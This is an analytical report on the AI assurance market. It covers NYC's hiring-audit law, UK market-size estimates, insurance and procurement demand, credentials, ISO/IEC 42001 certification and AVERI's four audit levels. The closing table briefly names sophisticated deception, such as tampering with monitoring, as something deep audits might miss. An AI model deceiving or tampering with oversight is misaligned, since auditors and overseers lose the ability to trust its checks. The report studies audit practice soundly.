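New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

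The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found, asked the employers for corrections, and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

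The true rate among ordinary employers may have been even lower than these figures. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, but it also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study.

Still, the other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The researchers list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice. An employer might:

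- not use an automated hiring tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking or waiting for an auditor;
- have paid for an audit and kept it private;
- send notices to candidates by email or post;
- have published the documents where few people would find them.

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers use the term "null compliance" instead of counting violations. The difference matters to auditors because an employer that hid its report has already paid for an audit, while one with no hiring tool had no reason to buy one.

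The law makes it easy for an employer to decide that its tool isn't covered. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. If it instead gives the score and the interview 35% each and the test 30%, it may not need one, and changing the weights costs much less than hiring an auditor.

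Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere, so the law had removed a potential audit customer.

The requirement to publish audits also discouraged compliance. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. A bad published result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for those fines at $547,500 a year.

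The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would miss that threshold. One employer had published ratios below 0.8 and then removed its report, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

Later counts found more audits, but not many. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites nineteen published in the law's first six months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted 44 reports from 31 organisations as of early November 2024. These reports contained 116 separate audits, because some covered several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants.

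Eleven auditors produced the 44 reports published over 16 months. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced about a fifth, or roughly nine reports, and BABL AI produced 16%, or seven. If each report cost $20,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, all 44 would have brought in $880,000. Unpublished audits would raise the total, but the market would be small even with several times as many audits.

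Employers were supposed to buy a new audit every year, but only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some employers may have stopped using their tools or withheld the new report. Almost all the employers that published again kept the same auditor, so an auditor that won an early client had a good chance of keeping it.

The law also lets an auditor combine data from different companies that use the same tool, so several employers can rely on one analysis. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical results. Sharing an analysis costs less than testing every employer's data separately, but it may reveal little about what happens to applicants at a particular company. Worse, a few auditors who lacked real data used test data, including scores from a random number generator.

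The city did little to push employers into buying audits. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department.

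The DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Sales of bias audits over the next year or two should show how much weak enforcement held down demand. Better enforcement may not be enough to raise demand if employers keep claiming that their tools fall outside the law.

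Law firms are using the comptroller's findings to warn clients. DLA Piper advises employers to list their hiring tools, get a compliant audit and consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review of existing audits. Privilege can allow an employer to withhold the review from an opponent in a lawsuit. This is anticipated demand too, but some of the money goes to lawyers, and the results may never become public.

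New York City's law created a market, though a much smaller one than its wording suggested. The frontier laws should be harder to escape. OpenAI cannot avoid the Illinois audit by giving a model's score less weight, because whether the law applies depends on the company's revenue and the computing power behind its models. Regulators will still need enough skilled staff to tell a good audit from a bad one. New York City's inspectors missed most of the problems in reports much simpler than an assessment of a frontier model.

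### Insurers, customers and investors

Insurers can create demand for assurance by refusing to pay for harm caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose insurer adopts such a clause may look for a separate AI policy. The insurer offering that policy has few past claims to base a price on, so it may want test results first.

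An AI exclusion doesn't help evaluators if the insurer refuses to cover AI on any terms, because a good test result won't get the client coverage.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) connects audits directly to insurance. Its standard for companies that sell AI agents, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. An auditor checks the seller's practices, testers try to make the agent fail, and the results can inform the terms of an insurance policy.

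The demand this creates depends on what the client gets for passing. Suppose a policy costs $200,000 a year and the audit costs $50,000. A 10% discount would save the client $20,000 a year, which isn't enough to justify the audit. If the insurer won't offer a policy without an audit, the client has to buy the audit or go uninsured.

Customers can put more pressure on a company than insurers can. A bank might refuse to sign a contract with the company behind the loan software until it provides results from an outside test or a certificate for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Losing the contract could cost the company far more than a fine, and the bank can enforce its demand without a regulator. If the contract includes a clause requiring the test or certificate, that clause also remains in force if the EU moves its deadline again, unless both sides agree to change it.

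One certificate can satisfy many customers. If 40 banks each ask a software company their own questions about bias and security, the company may find it cheaper to hire one respected assessor than to let every bank run its own tests. This works only if the banks trust the assessor and want to know roughly the same things.

techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, says that insurers already consider assurance when deciding what to cover, that investors require evidence of it, and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no numbers of policies, deals or contracts. Its members include companies that sell assurance, and it leads the industry group in a government-backed consortium to develop the profession, so it has reasons to be optimistic. The claims are plausible, but they are much weaker evidence of sales than the 44 reports from New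 York City.

Investors are probably the least regular source of work for assurance providers. A venture capital firm might ask whether a start-up's hiring tool discriminates before buying a stake, because a lawsuit could wipe out its investment. After investing, it may not ask again until the next funding round, whereas an insurer can ask at every policy renewal.

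## How large is the UK assurance market, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The most widely quoted figures for this market come from the UK government, which estimated in November 2024 that the country's 524 suppliers of AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the economy and employed 12,572 people. It classed 84 of the suppliers as specialised, meaning that assurance is part of their core business, and attributed about £360 million of the £1.01 billion to them.

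The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the economic estimates for DSIT. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) dates its study to May 2024. A contract notice on Contracts Finder (2023) records an award of £159,725 to Frontier Economics under the government's AI Assurance Programme, for work between November 29, 2023 and March 22, 2024. This was probably the contract for the market study, in which case the researchers gathered their data that winter. Companies file accounts months after the year ends, so part of the figure that the government dates to 2024 probably describes 2023 or even 2022.

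### What the £1.01 billion measures

The figure is gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. A consultancy that sells £1 million of AI audits and spends £300,000 on rent, software and subcontractors has a GVA of £700,000, most of which goes to wages and profit.

GVA avoids counting the same work twice. For example, Karner and colleagues report that British police hired the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and that the laboratory subcontracted a private company. If the police paid the laboratory £500,000 and it passed on £200,000, the two suppliers' sales would add up to £700,000, but GVA would count the subcontractor's £200,000 only once.

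GVA is also smaller than sales, and people confuse the two. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reported the £1.01 billion as revenues. The government's executive summary makes this mistake easy because it says the firms are "generating" £1.01 billion without mentioning GVA.

Assurance firms' actual sales may be two or three times their £1.01 billion of GVA. Across the whole AI sector, GVA was 35% of revenue in 2022 and 49% in 2024, based on figures in the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. At those ratios, assurance sales would be £2 billion to £2.9 billion. They may be lower, because consultancies spend little on anything except their own staff, which would make GVA a larger share of their revenue.

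The £360 million of GVA from specialised firms is harder to explain. It averages £4.3 million per firm, yet the government says most of these firms are micro, small or medium-sized. In the UK government's first *Artificial intelligence sector study*, GVA was about 60% of turnover for large AI firms and 20% for medium ones. It was negative for small and micro firms, which spent more on outside goods and services than they earned.

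Assurance consultancies should produce more GVA than start-ups that spend heavily on building AI products. But GVA across all 524 firms averages about £80,000 per employee, and at that rate a firm needs more than 50 people to produce £4.3 million. Either a few large specialists produce most of the £360 million, or the estimate attributes too much GVA to small firms.

### How to count an industry without a list

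To estimate the size of the market, researchers have to find the firms, decide which ones count, estimate how much of each firm's work is assurance, and calculate the GVA of that work. The UK government's main report gives the results and leaves the method to an accompanying annex by Frontier Economics. The main report doesn't explain how the researchers found the 524 firms or what evidence they used to include a firm.

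The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* points out that the system that classifies British companies by industry has no code for AI, so official statistics don't provide a ready-made list of AI companies. The study used 217 keywords, along with language models that searched websites, news and social media, to build a long-list of 3,421 companies, and ended up with 3,170.

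Frontier Economics had faced a similar problem in 2021, when the Open Data Institute (2021) commissioned it to study data assurance, which checks whether data and the way an organisation handles them can be trusted. For *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier Economics searched more than two million British businesses' descriptions of their services. It found it hard to identify a distinct market because firms in many traditional industries had added data assurance to their existing services.

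Frontier Economics may have used a different method for AI assurance, but any search based on companies' own descriptions has the same weakness. Such a search will easily find an accountancy firm that adds a page about "responsible AI" to its website, even if the firm has never had a client for that service. It might miss a small firm that has spent years testing banks' models under the name "model validation".

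The estimates also depend heavily on how assurance is defined. An earlier UK government roadmap cited the 2021 study's count of 890 data assurance firms with 30,000 staff, more than twice the workforce later estimated for AI assurance. Many AI systems fail because of bad data, so some of those staff could reasonably be counted in both totals.

### Who the 524 firms are

The government divides the suppliers into four groups:

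| Group | Firms | What the government discloses about its size |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | £360 million of GVA; mostly micro, small and medium-sized |
| AI developers | 225 | 96% of the workforce, together with the specialised companies |
| Diversified firms | 182 | The remaining 4%, together with in-house adopters |
| In-house adopters | 33 | The remaining 4%, together with diversified firms |

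Developers are the largest group by number and probably by value. The diversified firms and in-house adopters together have only about 500 assurance staff. At £80,000 each, those staff would produce about £40 million. Subtracting that and the specialists' £360 million from the total leaves about £610 million, or 60%, for the developers. This assumes everyone is equally productive, but even if the diversified firms' staff produced twice the average, developers would still account for more than half of the total.

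Some developers may sell checking tools to other companies, which would make them third parties when a customer uses those tools on someone else's model. Others may test only their own products. The main report does not separate the two groups, although it says supply is "concentrated in AI developers". The government's 2025 roadmap says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

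The 33 in-house adopters raise a similar doubt. When a bank pays its own staff to check its chatbot, their wages count towards GVA as AI assurance, but no outside evaluator earns anything from the work. The £1.01 billion therefore doesn't measure how much British companies pay independent assessors.

The total combines training and advice with software that tests models. It leaves out charities, universities and other research organisations because they don't provide commercial services, so it would have excluded Apollo Research, a non-profit at the time, even though developers were using its tests.

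For a diversified firm, the estimate depends on how much of its work the researchers count as AI assurance. QinetiQ, a defence contractor, tests and evaluates equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites, according to Karner and colleagues, and this work led to a demonstration in which a piloted aircraft worked with an autonomous one. An outsider would struggle to divide the contract's value between testing the autonomous aircraft's software, which is arguably AI assurance, and checking its landing gear, which isn't.

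Small changes to such shares can change the total substantially. The 182 diversified firms and 33 adopters average just over two assurance staff each, so the researchers must have counted only a small fraction of the staff at any large consultancy. If the diversified firms employed 1,000 people each on average, counting 2% of their employees as assurance staff instead of 0.2% would add almost 3,300 workers, about a quarter of the published workforce.

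The government has also used a much lower count. Its September 2025 roadmap gives "over 524 companies" in the minister's foreword but "161 UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction. It attributes the 161 to the 2024 analysis but doesn't explain the difference. The lower count may exclude foreign firms that sell in Britain, or developers that mostly check their own work.

Comparing the assurance estimate with the size of the whole AI sector gives another reason to suspect that the estimate uses a broad definition. The sector study put the sector's GVA at £5.8 billion in 2023 and £11.8 billion in 2024. The assurance estimate equals 17% of the 2023 figure or 9% of the 2024 one. Even 9% is a large share for checking a technology when the government's survey found that most business leaders were not comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing rules. Some assurance suppliers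 are outside the AI sector, which weakens the comparison, but the developers that dominate the assurance total should be inside it.

Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* counted only 66 firms that protect AI systems from attack, of which 14 were specialists and 52 broader cybersecurity companies. The median firm had 16 UK employees. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), the web version of the same study, describes the method as experimental. Security is only one part of assurance, so this count and the 524 firms counted across assurance could both be right. The smaller count would be more useful to a start-up deciding whether the market has room for another AI security tester.

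### Did the number of specialists really grow fivefold?

The government compares its 84 specialised firms with 17 in its "2023 AI Sector Study" and concludes that this group has grown significantly in two years. The 17 probably came from the first sector study, which covered 2022. The next one, *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, began only in February 2024, when Frontier Economics was already at work.

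Perspective Economics, which produced the sector studies, searched for AI companies of every kind. That search could easily miss a firm that audits other people's models but builds none. Frontier Economics searched specifically for assurance suppliers, so it should have found more of them even if no new firm had opened.

The study's own growth rate also makes a fivefold rise hard to believe. Its forecast implies that the whole market had been growing by about 18.5% a year. At that rate, the market would have grown by £290 million over the two years, from roughly £720 million to £1.01 billion. If the 17 earlier specialists were as large on average as the later 84, specialists' GVA would have risen from £73 million to £360 million. That is nearly all of the market's increase, and it leaves almost no growth for the developers in the two years when generative AI took off.

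Some of the 67 extra firms are surely new, since the number of AI companies in the sector studies rose by 17% between 2022 and 2023 alone. But many may have existed all along. Researchers could check how many of the 84 firms were already trading in 2022 by looking them up at Companies House, the official register.

The government adds that 80% of the specialised firms show "growth signals", but its main text does not define the term. Hiring staff and winning a contract are both signs of growth, but only the contract shows that customers are buying.

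### Is Britain ahead of America, Germany and France?

The government says Britain's assurance market is larger relative to economic activity than those of the United States, Germany and France. But the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so the American market could be seven times as large in pounds and still be smaller by this measure. A British evaluator looking for customers would care more about absolute size.

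The main text gives no figures for the other three countries. A fair comparison would need equally thorough searches in all four, with the same rules for deciding which firms count. The government notes that Americans often say "AI risk management" for what it calls "AI assurance", so a search that relied on British terms would miss American firms doing the same work. German and French websites would need separate lists of keywords. The published ranking is therefore weak evidence that Britain is ahead, though it may well be, given the size of its financial and professional services industries.

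The British figure is hard to reconcile with estimates of the world market. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a market study that put worldwide AI assurance at $1.63 billion in 2023 and forecast $276 billion by 2030. Britain's £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, or four-fifths of the 2023 world total, although Britain has only about 3% of the world economy. The two studies must be measuring different things. The forecast would also require the world market to more than double every year for seven years.

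### Why the market might be smaller than it should be

Frontier Economics concluded that both supply and demand were below their potential. Its report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, identifies four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure.

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows something important that the other doesn't. A bank buying a bias audit often can't judge whether the auditor is any good, so it may choose the cheapest one or buy nothing. The auditor can also be the side that lacks information, if the developer won't show it how the model works.

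Positive externalities are benefits that go to people who didn't pay for them. If the bank's audit uncovers a flaw in widely used loan software, other banks and their applicants gain too. The bank considers only its own benefit when deciding how much to spend, so it buys less assurance than would be best for everyone.

Frontier Economics found that businesses did not know how British rules would apply to AI in future or how they would fit with foreign ones such as the EU's AI Act. This uncertainty leads companies to wait, and the EU's later decision to postpone its high-risk rules suggests that those who waited had good reason to.

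Coordination failure occurs when everyone would gain from a common approach but nobody has enough reason to create it alone. For example, banks may never agree on what a shared certificate should cover, even if they would all accept one. In the government's survey, 31% of respondents named the lack of internationally standard terminology as an obstacle.

The study's remedies range from accreditation to support for research and development, but there is little evidence that they would lead to much more spending. Frontier Economics says its interviewees thought supply lagged behind possible demand, but anyone who sells assurance has an interest in thinking so. The government puts the gap between current turnover and possible demand at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a nearly fivefold range, and possible demand may not lead to orders.

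Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people in British defence and security in 2025, who described some of the same barriers, including poor access to information and unclear regulatory guidance. But they found that intelligence agencies did most of their assurance themselves, because they had the skills and had started when few outside firms existed. In such cases the lack of sales doesn't indicate a market failure. Removing all four barriers might not lead to any new contracts for outside evaluators if an agency's own staff do the job well.

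### Two forecasts for 2035

The government has published two very different forecasts of the market's GVA in 2035, both starting from £1.01 billion. Each forecast's yearly growth rate over the 11 years is (final value ÷ starting value)^(1/11) − 1.

| GVA in 2035 | Growth needed each year from 2024 | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | About 18.5% | The growth of the last five years continues, even if many barriers remain |
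| £18.8 billion | About 30% | Britain addresses the barriers to widespread AI adoption |

Frontier Economics presents £6.53 billion as roughly the size the market will reach if past growth continues. The body of the government's 2024 report presents the figure the same way, and adds that the market could grow further if the remaining problems are dealt with. In the foreword, however, the minister says that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken". The executive summary makes a similar claim, on the condition that "opportunities to drive future growth are realised".

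These statements are consistent if you read them very carefully, since the market could reach £6.53 billion without new policies and exceed it with them. Readers understandably missed this distinction. techUK (2024) made the growth depend on policy, telling its members that the market could grow to over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed". FM magazine's *UK government announces AI assurance investment for businesses* presented the same figure as the official expectation, reporting from a government news release that the market was "expected" to grow sixfold. If Frontier Economics is right, only growth above £6.53 billion would be due to the government's measures.

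The projection relies on a growth rate from the previous five years, which may be too high. The government describes its 2024 analysis as the first of its kind, so the researchers must have reconstructed the market's earlier size. If they used the histories of firms that still existed in 2024, they missed those that had closed, which would make the earlier market look too small and its growth too fast. Even an accurate rate would be a poor guide to the next 11 years, because young industries often grow quickly from a tiny base and then slow down.

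On the other hand, growth in AI could make the assurance market grow faster. In the sector study, the AI sector's GVA more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, a much faster rate than 18.5% a year. Some of that rise is genuine, but the number of AI firms also rose by 58% in 2024, and some of the additions may be older companies that had started to advertise AI.

The 2025 roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion is almost three times the earlier one, and the roadmap gives no method for it. Its condition also concerns barriers to using AI in general, whereas Frontier Economics' four barriers concern buying and selling assurance. Faster adoption could lead to more checking, but estimating that effect would require knowing how much extra AI the government expects and what share of spending goes on assurance.

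£18.8 billion is 59% more than the GVA of Britain's AI sector in 2024. Even £6.53 billion is well above the contribution of Britain's cybersecurity industry, which the government's earlier assurance roadmap put at nearly £4 billion in 2019, with 43,000 workers. The minister's 2024 foreword describes what appears to be the same £4 billion as the value of the "assurance ecosystem for cyber security". Cybersecurity also includes firewalls and antivirus software, so this description makes assurance look like a much bigger business than it is.

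Publications in 2026 were still repeating the 2024 estimate. Karner and colleagues used it in January alongside the £18.8 billion forecast, and *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* paired it with the £6.5 billion forecast in July. techUK's *One year on*, published for the roadmap's first anniversary, says the market is "growing fast" and supports this with the same 2024 figure, but a single estimate can't show growth.

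A new study in 2026 could test the forecasts. At 18.5% a year the market would now be worth about £1.4 billion, and at 30% about £1.7 billion. Treating the developers or the large consultancies differently could change the result by more than that £300 million gap, so the study would have to use exactly the same definitions as before. The Office for National Statistics is working on a firmer statistical basis. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out its plan for an account that would bring together AI activity from across the economy, though assurance would still be a small and awkward category within it.

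### How much of the total is frontier evaluation?

Very little of the £1.01 billion can come from outside testing of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people do this work worldwide. As a rough upper limit, if there were 500, all working for commercial firms in Britain and each producing the British assurance average of £80,000 in GVA, their combined GVA would be £40 million, or 4% of the British total.

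Most of the 500 specialists don't work for commercial evaluators in Britain, and the estimate excludes the staff of AISI and METR. If 60 of the 500 did, they would produce about £5 million a year, or 0.5% of the total. Frontier specialists may each produce far more than £80,000 a year, but tripling that figure would only raise their share to about 1.4%.

AISI's purchases suggest a similar scale. They total about £9 million a year, less than 1% of £1.01 billion, and not all of them were for evaluation. The purchases are sales and the £1.01 billion is GVA, so the two aren't directly comparable, but putting them on the same basis would make the share even smaller.

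Developers' own testing, which is first-party work, could be a larger part of the total if Frontier Economics counted safety teams at companies such as London-based Google DeepMind. For a firm like Apollo or Irregular, the number of frontier developers willing to hire it matters far more than whether the British assurance market reaches £6.53 billion or £18.8 billion, because almost all of either sum would go to companies doing other kinds of work.

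## How can a buyer tell whether an assurance provider is competent?

Even after an audit of its loan software, a bank may not know whether the auditor was competent. It cannot tell from the report which tests the auditor skipped. If the software treats some applicants unfairly in a way that nobody tested for, the bank may not find out for years.

Careful auditors struggle to charge enough for their work when buyers can't judge its quality. Suppose a careful bias audit costs the auditor £40,000 and is worth £60,000 to a bank, while a cheap certificate costs £5,000 to produce and is worth £8,000. If half the auditors are careful and the bank can't tell which, hiring one at random is worth £34,000 to it on average. The bank won't pay more than that, and a careful auditor would lose money at that price, so careful auditors cut corners or leave the market. The bank then finds only cheap certificates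 for sale and pays at most £8,000, although it would have paid a careful auditor enough to make a profit if it could have identified one.

Economists call this adverse selection, which doesn't always drive out good work. The textbook example is the used-car market. With these numbers, careful auditors can stay in business if they make up at least 62% of the market, because an average audit is then worth £40,000 or more. A credential can therefore help without being perfect, as long as it keeps out enough careless firms.

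Some buyers also prefer a cheap certificate. A software company that needs one to win a contract with a bank may not care how good the audit was, provided the bank can't tell. The bank therefore has to be able to recognise good work even though the software company chose the auditor.

Nobody knows how much poor assurance work is being sold. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government called the quality of British assurance services "currently unclear" and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That finding is loosely worded and covers tools rather than auditors, but the worry is reasonable because a few of New York City's hiring audits used scores from a random number generator.

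### Checking people, methods or firms

The roadmap considers three ways to give buyers a sign of quality:

| Route | What someone checks | Who checks | What has to exist first | Weaknesses the government names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional credentials | A person's knowledge, skills and experience | A certification body or professional authority | Training, qualifications and an agreed list of skills | The profession's boundaries are unclear; a regulated body may be premature |
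| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | A certification body | Technical standards for each method | Slow, costly and hard to update; may imply agreement where there is none |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency | UKAS, the national accreditation service | Standards against which to assess the firm | Few relevant standards, with a narrow scope |

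A professional credential can be a certification, which people typically earn by completing training in a subject, or a registration, for which an authority assesses the skills and experience they already have, as happens with dentists. The government gives the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which wrote a common standard of competence for people who work in cybersecurity.

A buyer would learn more about an auditor's work from process certification. BSI already uses ISO/IEC 24027, an international standard for measuring bias, in its algorithm auditing service. If auditors could be certified against that standard, buyers could expect similar measurements from different auditors. The government's main worry comes from experience with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the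 cost put many firms off. After a year's wait, an AI auditor might be certified for a method it no longer used.

Accreditation is difficult because assurance firms do such different work. One writes policies for hospitals and another tests chatbots by attacking them, so any test of competence that covered both would have to be vague.

The government chose professional credentials first because it thought the market too immature for the other two routes. It suggested starting with auditors, whose work is better established than the rest of the field. This order is sensible because an auditor's general skills should go out of date more slowly than a particular test. However, a credential reveals little about any one audit, because even a well-qualified auditor who gets three days and no access to the training data will still miss things.

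The Alan Turing Institute's research for the roadmap found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and few are practical. It also found that auditors need to judge an AI system's wider effects on society, which are harder to examine, as well as its technical compliance.

Accountants already have a standard, ISAE 3000, for checking things other than company accounts. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, says that assurers can apply it to AI but that people disagree about whether it is sufficient (ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, 2025). It can make an assurer gather evidence and report in a disciplined way, but it doesn't cover how to test a model for bias.

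### What the government has done since

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. Since the launch, the trade body techUK has led the Industry Advisory Group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI.

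These organisations know a lot about credentials, but several would benefit from selling them. BSI certifies companies, UKAS accredits certifiers, and BCS awards professional qualifications. The founding members don't include a specialist frontier evaluator such as METR or Apollo, or a bank or hospital that buys assurance. techUK's group may partly fill these gaps.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

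- a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it;
- a guide to the information that assurers need from their clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on making British credentials work abroad;
- recommendations on building the profession.

The guide to the information an audit requires could be the most useful item for a first-time buyer. For example, a bank that knows a bias audit normally requires past loan decisions can be suspicious of an auditor who never asks for them. A voluntary register would help less unless someone investigates complaints and removes bad auditors.

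In September 2026, techUK reported that work on the skills framework, the code and the information guide was under way. It still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the industry's problems, so the consortium had not yet given buyers a standard for judging suppliers.

The consortium also cannot make anyone use its standards, so a voluntary credential will spread only if buyers start asking for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) had already set out options for professionalising assurance. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace: using market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Institute argues that organisations will have to create shared definitions and practices themselves if governments rely on market incentives instead of regulation.

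DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament, also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of checking AI. The fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, and its first round was due to open in spring 2026.

Most of the £11 million fund may already have gone to NPL's Centre for AI Measurement. NPL calls the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If all of NPL's £10.5 million contract came from the fund, only £500,000 would be left for everyone else. But the four-year contract costs £12.6 million with VAT, according to Find a Tender, which is more than the whole fund, so the government may be using other money too.

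DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition, arguing in its Find a Tender notice that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative. The argument is plausible because NPL is Britain's national measurement institute. The OECD's entry for the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in July, lists no competitive awards. In September, techUK still said the fund was about to take applications.

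The Centre plans to develop repeatable, comparable methods for testing AI and for stating how uncertain the results are, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. These methods could eventually give buyers a check that credentials can't, because a bank could have two auditors test the same system and see whether their results agreed within the stated margins.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

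Buyers can already ask for a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A certificate attests that the organisation's management system meets the standard, not that any model is safe.

A certifier assessing the company that sells loan software built on the model Heron would check that somebody was responsible for the risks, that the company had a procedure for assessing them, and that staff followed it and corrected problems. The certifier would not have to run any loan applications through the software. The company could follow its procedures and still sell a biased product if its own bias test were too weak to find anything.

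Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) told manufacturers that certification offers independent assurance "that their AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that somebody had tested the AI.

The certificate's value also depends on the certifier's competence. A general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, requires organisations that certify management systems to be competent, impartial and consistent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, so that different certifiers have similar technical competence, according to UKAS.

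UKAS accredits certifiers that have shown they have the systems and processes to do the work competently (UKAS, *Schedule of Accreditation* for BSI, 2026). In its pilot programme, it observed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS reported that seven certifiers were in the first group and another 12 were applying. BSI became the first to gain accreditation, on November 17, 2025 (BSI, 2025), and LRQA and ISOQAR have also gained it.

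A bank that relies on an accredited certificate is therefore trusting three assessments. UKAS has assessed BSI, BSI has assessed the software company's management, and the software company has assessed its own product. The company's own staff may be the only people who have tested the software, so the bank needs test results as well as the certificate. The certificate is still useful, because a company that has a procedure for handling complaints about bias and follows it is a safer choice than one with no procedure.

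UKAS has also begun to accredit certifiers of people. The first was the training and certification company PECB, which gained accreditation on August 18, 2026 for its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor certificates (PECB, 2026). These certificates should help a buyer find someone who can audit a management system, but not someone who can get past a model's safeguards. PECB gained accreditation before the consortium had finished its skills framework, so employers may get used to a private company's definition of competence before they see the government-backed one.

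### AVERI's four levels of assurance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not establish whether a frontier developer's models are dangerous. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors of those developers to state how deeply they looked. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI is mainly a research institute and doesn't intend to become a large auditor, although it plans pilot audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. The donors included employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from wider auditing (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

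Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026:

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an external interface, plus some private information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Achievable already |
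| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, training logs, safety documents and staff across several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
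| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at AAL-3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

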